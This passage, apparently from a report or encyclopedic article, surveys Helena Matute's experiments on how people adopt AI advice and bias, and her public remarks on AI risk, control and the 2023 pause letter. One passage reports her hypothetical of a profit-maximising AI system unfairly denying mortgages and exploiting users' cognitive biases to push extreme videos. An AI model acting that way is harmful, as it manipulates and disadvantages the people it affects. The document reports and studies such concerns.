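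The researchers suspected that the first assessment acts as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements about three defendants and rate the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. One group saw the supposed AI's assessment and confirmed or modified it before giving their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment first. The AI's assessment matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

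In the third case, 66% of those who judged first gave the verdict that the witness statements supported, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's assessment. After the first group saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or change their verdict, only 43% gave the right one. The other group's figure at the same step was 34%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

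When participants could confirm or modify the AI's wrong assessment, only 25 of the 150 accepted it, while 58 gave the right verdict and 67 chose a medium probability of guilt. The wrong advice seems to have made people unsure more often than it convinced them. Some of this uncertainty came from the cases themselves, since a third of those who judged first missed the right verdict before seeing any advice.

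A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers, used nine cases, clearer witness statements and a scale from 0 to 100. The AI was wrong in three of them. When the witnesses in those cases pointed to innocence, people who had seen the AI's assessment before judging rated guilt at 28, compared with 18 for those who judged first. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the ratings were 71 and 80 respectively. Once both groups had seen the AI's wrong assessments, only about 30% of each got all three cases right. In the first experiment, seeing correct assessments before judging had helped, but this advantage was not statistically significant in the larger one.

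Agudo and colleagues concluded that people should probably judge first and then use the AI for a second opinion, with an outside person or committee resolving disagreements. Judging first did not improve participants' final decisions, so the experiments support the first part of this advice only if someone records the initial judgment and takes it seriously. The researchers did not test having an outside person or committee resolve disagreements. They used members of the public instead of officials, citing earlier work in which the two groups had behaved similarly.

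Agreement with the AI was lower in the laboratory than in the RisCanvi figures, but the two are not directly comparable. The officials' figure covers all assessments, including correct ones, while the experiments counted agreement only when the AI was wrong. Officials may also have less time, or more to lose by overruling the system. A separate study, *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), found another weakness in human review, which is that people were slightly less likely to adjust the recommendations with the largest errors (60%) than those with smaller ones (64%).

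Some of the witness statements came from ForenPsy, a bank of three criminal cases with 15 statements each, which Mario Álvarez Lafuente developed with colleagues at the laboratory. His 2025 thesis, *Influencia de los algoritmos de inteligencia artificial en las decisiones humanas*, directed by Matute, used such cases to study simulated juries of members of the public eligible for jury service. It first examined the order in which jurors receive evidence and how often they have to give a judgment, both of which can affect a verdict without any AI. Three further experiments examined whether an algorithm's recommendation changes judgments based on witness statements, and one of them included a warning that algorithms make mistakes. In the acknowledgements, Álvarez Lafuente calls himself Matute's last doctoral student.

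### Warning people about errors

A warning would be a convenient solution if it worked. Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiments mainly tested whether it does, using the Lindsay Syndrome task. In the first, 175 students used the AI after reading that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The first two messages are equivalent, and both slightly overstated the real error rate of 16.7%.

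While the AI was on, the group told about its 20% error rate misclassified 13% of the critical images, compared with 20% for the group told about its 80% accuracy and 29% for the group told nothing. After the AI was off, the groups ranked in the same order (7%, 13% and 19%), but the differences were no longer statistically significant. The uninformed group estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the truth than the other groups' estimates, so they evidently followed the AI despite knowing that it made mistakes.

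In the second experiment, half of the 198 online volunteers read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Those who read it misclassified about 17% of the critical images with the AI's help and 14% afterwards without it, compared with 30% and 28% for those who read no warning. This is the best evidence that warnings reduce how much people inherit an AI's bias.

The third experiment, with 243 people, was less encouraging. The warning made almost no difference while the AI was on (32% against 35%). Afterwards the warned group misclassified 15% of the critical images and the unwarned group 24%, but this difference was not statistically significant either. Vicente and Matute nevertheless concluded that the warning had helped, because the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI, while the warned group did not. This argument is indirect,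 since a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not establish that the two groups differ, and the direct comparison was inconclusive.

Vicente and Matute also cite a 2024 study by Gaba and colleagues in which people trusted a fair model less when it came with an explicit warning about bias. They therefore recommend that a warning match the system's actual error rate, which someone must first measure.

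## What Matute has said in public about AI and its risks

Matute has discussed AI in lectures, interviews and announcements of her research. Some of her concerns, such as people's trust in bad advice, come from her laboratory's experiments, while others, including jobs, surveillance and autonomous weapons, are outside its research. She generally presents AI as a powerful and useful technology that can do serious harm if society does not control it. She wants regulators to consider how it affects the people who use it.

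### Care robots and jobs

Matute's lecture to doctoral students at the Universidad de Burgos, "Artificial Intelligences in a World of Humans", is probably the earliest of these statements. The university's account of it is undated, but it mentions several years of EU funding for Robot-Era, a project that began in 2012, so she probably spoke in the middle or late 2010s. She considered the robots in films a very distant prospect and talked instead about systems that already record what people do and use the data to find out what predicts their behaviour.

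She was enthusiastic about several uses of AI. Diagnostic systems could draw on far more data than any doctor, and she said they were proving very effective. Robot-Era and similar projects were developing robots to help older people who live alone. The robots could heat and serve food, remind their owners to take their medicine, and encourage them to go for a walk. Trials were under way in sheltered flats and care homes.

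Matute was more worried about work. She expected AI to bring major changes within a few years, increasing effectiveness but also disrupting existing kinds of jobs. Complaining about a lack of planning, she said, "Aún no hemos decidido qué vamos a hacer con los humanos" ("We still haven't decided what we are going to do with the humans"). The university's account includes no estimate of how many jobs would disappear.

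She also told the students that AI was producing art that people liked better than human art. Agudo's thesis experiments seem to conflict with this, since people undervalued art when they knew an AI had made it. Both could be true if people like a work until they learn that an AI made it. Matute wanted psychologists, lawyers, doctors and economists to join engineers in discussing questions such as what AI systems should look like and how their arrival would affect people psychologically.

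### Harm from machines that are not conscious

In *Artificial intelligence at stake*, the Basque science magazine Elhuyar asked Matute and Gorka Azkune, a computer scientist at the University of the Basque Country, the same questions about AI's potential, shortcomings and risks. They gave different answers about where the danger lies. The interviews are undated but probably precede the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, because Azkune said researchers still did not know how to make good use of unlabelled data, which chatbots mostly learn from.

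Azkune thought AI was like any other technology, which people can use well or badly. He wanted the law to regulate the purpose rather than the technology, so that someone who manipulates voters would face a penalty whatever tools they used. He thought it very unlikely that a system would decide for itself to cause harm.

Matute agreed that conscious machines were far off, but she complained that people use this as an excuse not to worry. A system can hurt people without being aware of it. One that a company sets to maximise profit might refuse mortgages to the poorest applicants without giving a reason, or deny someone health insurance. It might also exploit the cognitive biases of adults and children to make them click on advertisements and watch increasingly extreme videos. Nobody has to intend any of this, because the system is pursuing a goal that differs from the goals of the people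 it affects. Matute therefore thought that lawmakers should concentrate on the damage and that consciousness was the least important issue.

A difficulty with Azkune's rule follows from her argument. The rule works well against a campaign that sets out to manipulate voters, because there is a bad purpose to punish. It is harder to apply to a bank that only wants to avoid bad loans but whose system treats some applicants unfairly. Azkune himself gave an example of unintended harm when he said that systems pick up sexist attitudes from the human writing they learn from. Matute wanted the law to establish who is responsible for damage caused by AI, though she did not say whether that should be the developer, the company using the system or someone else.

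Matute's laboratory has tested some of these concerns more directly than others. In the interview, Matute said that people rely too much on AI's advice about whom to hire or keep in prison, and the later experiments on judgments of guilt examined a similar problem. The evidence on manipulation is weaker, because the 2021 experiments showed that an algorithm could influence which stranger people chose but did not involve children, advertising or extreme videos.

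Matute also made her clearest remarks about controlling AI in the Elhuyar interview. She said that AI systems must do what people want and respect values such as democracy. Before advancing in riskier areas, she said, society should have adequate systems of control, good cybersecurity and, apparently, ways of switching AI off (the English translation has "extinction mechanisms"). She asked whether society could accept constant surveillance, facial recognition in streets and schools, and autonomous weapons. She was calling for precautions against serious harm, but she did not predict that AI would escape human control or cause human extinction, and she gave no probability for either.

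### A loop between people and AI

In 2022 Matute's public work on AI was mainly about the biases that systems take from people. On 2 November she discussed the subject with the pharmacologist Jordi Camí at the CCCB, Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture. Their conversation, *The biases of artificial intelligence*, also covered how artificial and natural intelligence differ and how the two might relate in the coming decades. According to the University of Deusto, she also published an article that year with Naroa Martínez and Agudo on human cognitive biases in AI.

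On 3 October 2023, the university announced the results of Vicente and Matute's experiments on whether people inherit bias from AI, and warned of a "dangerous loop". Developers train AI systems on past human decisions, so the systems learn any systematic errors in them. People who use the systems may then learn those errors and repeat them in their own decisions, which developers can use to train the next system. Matute told Scientific American, in *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, that she was "very worried" about the start of a loop that "will be very difficult to get out of".

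Her experiments tested only one step of this loop, from AI to people. They do not show that errors would grow with each cycle, and for clear-cut cases they suggest the opposite. After using the simulated AI, people repeated its error in only a minority of the type of images it had got wrong. If a developer trained a new system on those decisions, most of the examples would be right, and the system would probably learn the correct rule.

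Borderline cases are more worrying. When an image had no correct answer, people who had used the AI classified it in the direction of the AI's error more often than not. Most of those decisions would therefore reflect the AI's bias, and a system trained on them would probably learn it too. The loop could persist where the evidence is ambiguous and decisions are hard to prove wrong.

Errors could also grow if AI systems exaggerate the biases in their data, and the university said there was extensive evidence that they do. Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar point to Scientific American, citing a 2023 Bloomberg analysis that found generative AI may show stronger racial and gender biases than people.

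Other experts the magazine interviewed disagreed about how much the experiments meant for medicine. Joseph Kvedar, a professor of dermatology at Harvard Medical School, called their design "almost flawless" as psychology, but thought they had very limited implications for doctors because they involved neither trained clinicians nor approved diagnostic software. Keith Dreyer, of the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute, agreed and said the premise did not match medical imaging. The psychologist Lisa Fazio, of Vanderbilt University, was more impressed by the finding that people could repeat an AI's bias after they had stopped using it.

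Kidd suggested a possible example outside medicine. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing software in 2020, but police officials who had used it for years to decide where to send officers may have absorbed its likely bias. This is speculation, but researchers could investigate it by comparing patrol decisions from before, during and after the software's use. Similar records may exist wherever an institution has withdrawn an AI system, and they would be a better test of lasting effects than a 15-minute task.

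Kidd also thought that AI might be more persuasive than a human adviser because it delivers right and wrong answers with the same apparent confidence. A person who is unsure might pause, look away or say "um". The simulated AI in Matute's experiments gave no such clues, since it only labelled each image "positive" or "negative". Some developers are trying to add signals of uncertainty to their systems, and repeating the experiment with such signals could show whether they help.

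Matute and Kidd both complained that developers reveal too little about how they build and train their systems, which makes bias harder to remove. Dreyer said this was a problem even with approved medical tools. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates diagnostic programs that use machine learning, but when the article appeared, no uniform federal rule required disclosure of data about them.

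Matute also said that everyone "needs to have a lot more knowledge of how these AI systems work". Her own results give some reason to doubt that general knowledge would be enough. Noticing the AI's mistakes did not stop participants from following its wrong advice, and the laboratory's later tests of warnings had mixed results. Specific knowledge might be more useful. For example, a doctor who knows that a system learned mostly from older patients has a reason to check its advice about younger ones.

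### Testing users as well as software

The university's 2023 announcement also called for evidence-based regulation that would cover the psychology of people working with AI as well as the technical features of the systems. Matute made this argument to computer scientists on 27 September 2024, when she spoke in a lecture series on ethics, law and the profession at the Universidad Complutense de Madrid. According to her abstract, AI can be very beneficial, but many studies show that it can also do great harm unless the people working on it aim for the well-being of humanity. She wanted tests of how AI interacts with and influences users, in addition to technical checks such as software audits.

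An auditor could calculate the accuracy of the simulated AI in the Lindsay Syndrome task, and identify the type of image that caused its errors, by comparing its labels with the correct diagnoses. But only an experiment with users could show how often they copied the errors, or whether they kept making them after the labels disappeared.

Testing users can also reveal problems in how an institution uses a system. In the laboratory's experiments on judgments of guilt, people made worse judgments when they saw the AI's wrong assessment before making their own. An audit of the software would not reveal this problem, because the AI's assessment was the same in either order.

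Such tests would be slower and more expensive than an audit of the software alone. Researchers would need to recruit people who resemble the system's real users and compare them with a group working without it. They might have to repeat the tests whenever the developer changed the system or an institution changed how its staff used it. Systems that advise on serious decisions, such as medical diagnosis or parole, would be a sensible place to start. Matute's abstract does not cover these practical questions, including who should run the tests and how much influence on users would be too much.

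Matute has since spoken in public about misinformation as well as AI. At a Lilly Foundation event in Madrid called "Don't Be Fooled by Pseudo-Science", she discussed research-backed ways of countering it, according to the University of Deusto's *Deusto at “Science Encounter 25” to tackle scientific misinformation* (2025).

### Whether to pause AI development

Matute does not endorse a pause in AI development in the published accounts of these lectures and interviews. She came closest in the Elhuyar interview, when she said that adequate controls should come before advances in riskier areas. She did not say which work should stop in the meantime, or for how long.

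Campaigners for a pause have been more specific than Matute. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. The institute later organised a statement against developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. The Decoder reported in *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* that more than 1,000 experts and public figures supported the statement, and that the 2023 letter had not slowed the industry. Matute's condition, like the later statement, puts safety first, but it is far too general to count as support for either proposal.

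Nuria Oliver, the scientific director of the research institute ELLIS Alicante in Spain, opposed the 2023 letter. In an article for *El País*, *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence*, Oliver (2023) called the limit vague because OpenAI had revealed so little about GPT-4's capabilities. She also thought six months was far too short to work out how to govern AI, since the European Union had already spent more than two years on its AI Act.

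She objected mainly that the letter concentrated on hypothetical threats to humanity's existence and neglected the harm AI was already doing. She listed discrimination, manipulation, lack of transparency, invasion of privacy and the exploitation of the workers who label data, among other problems. She wanted regulation and public education to deal with these.

Oliver did not mention Matute, but several of these problems also concern Matute. Oliver's criticisms of the letter's wording and timetable are stronger than her claim that worrying about future AI distracts people from present harm. Matute discussed both in the same interview, asking for protection against unfair mortgage decisions and for better ways to control AI before it advances in riskier areas.
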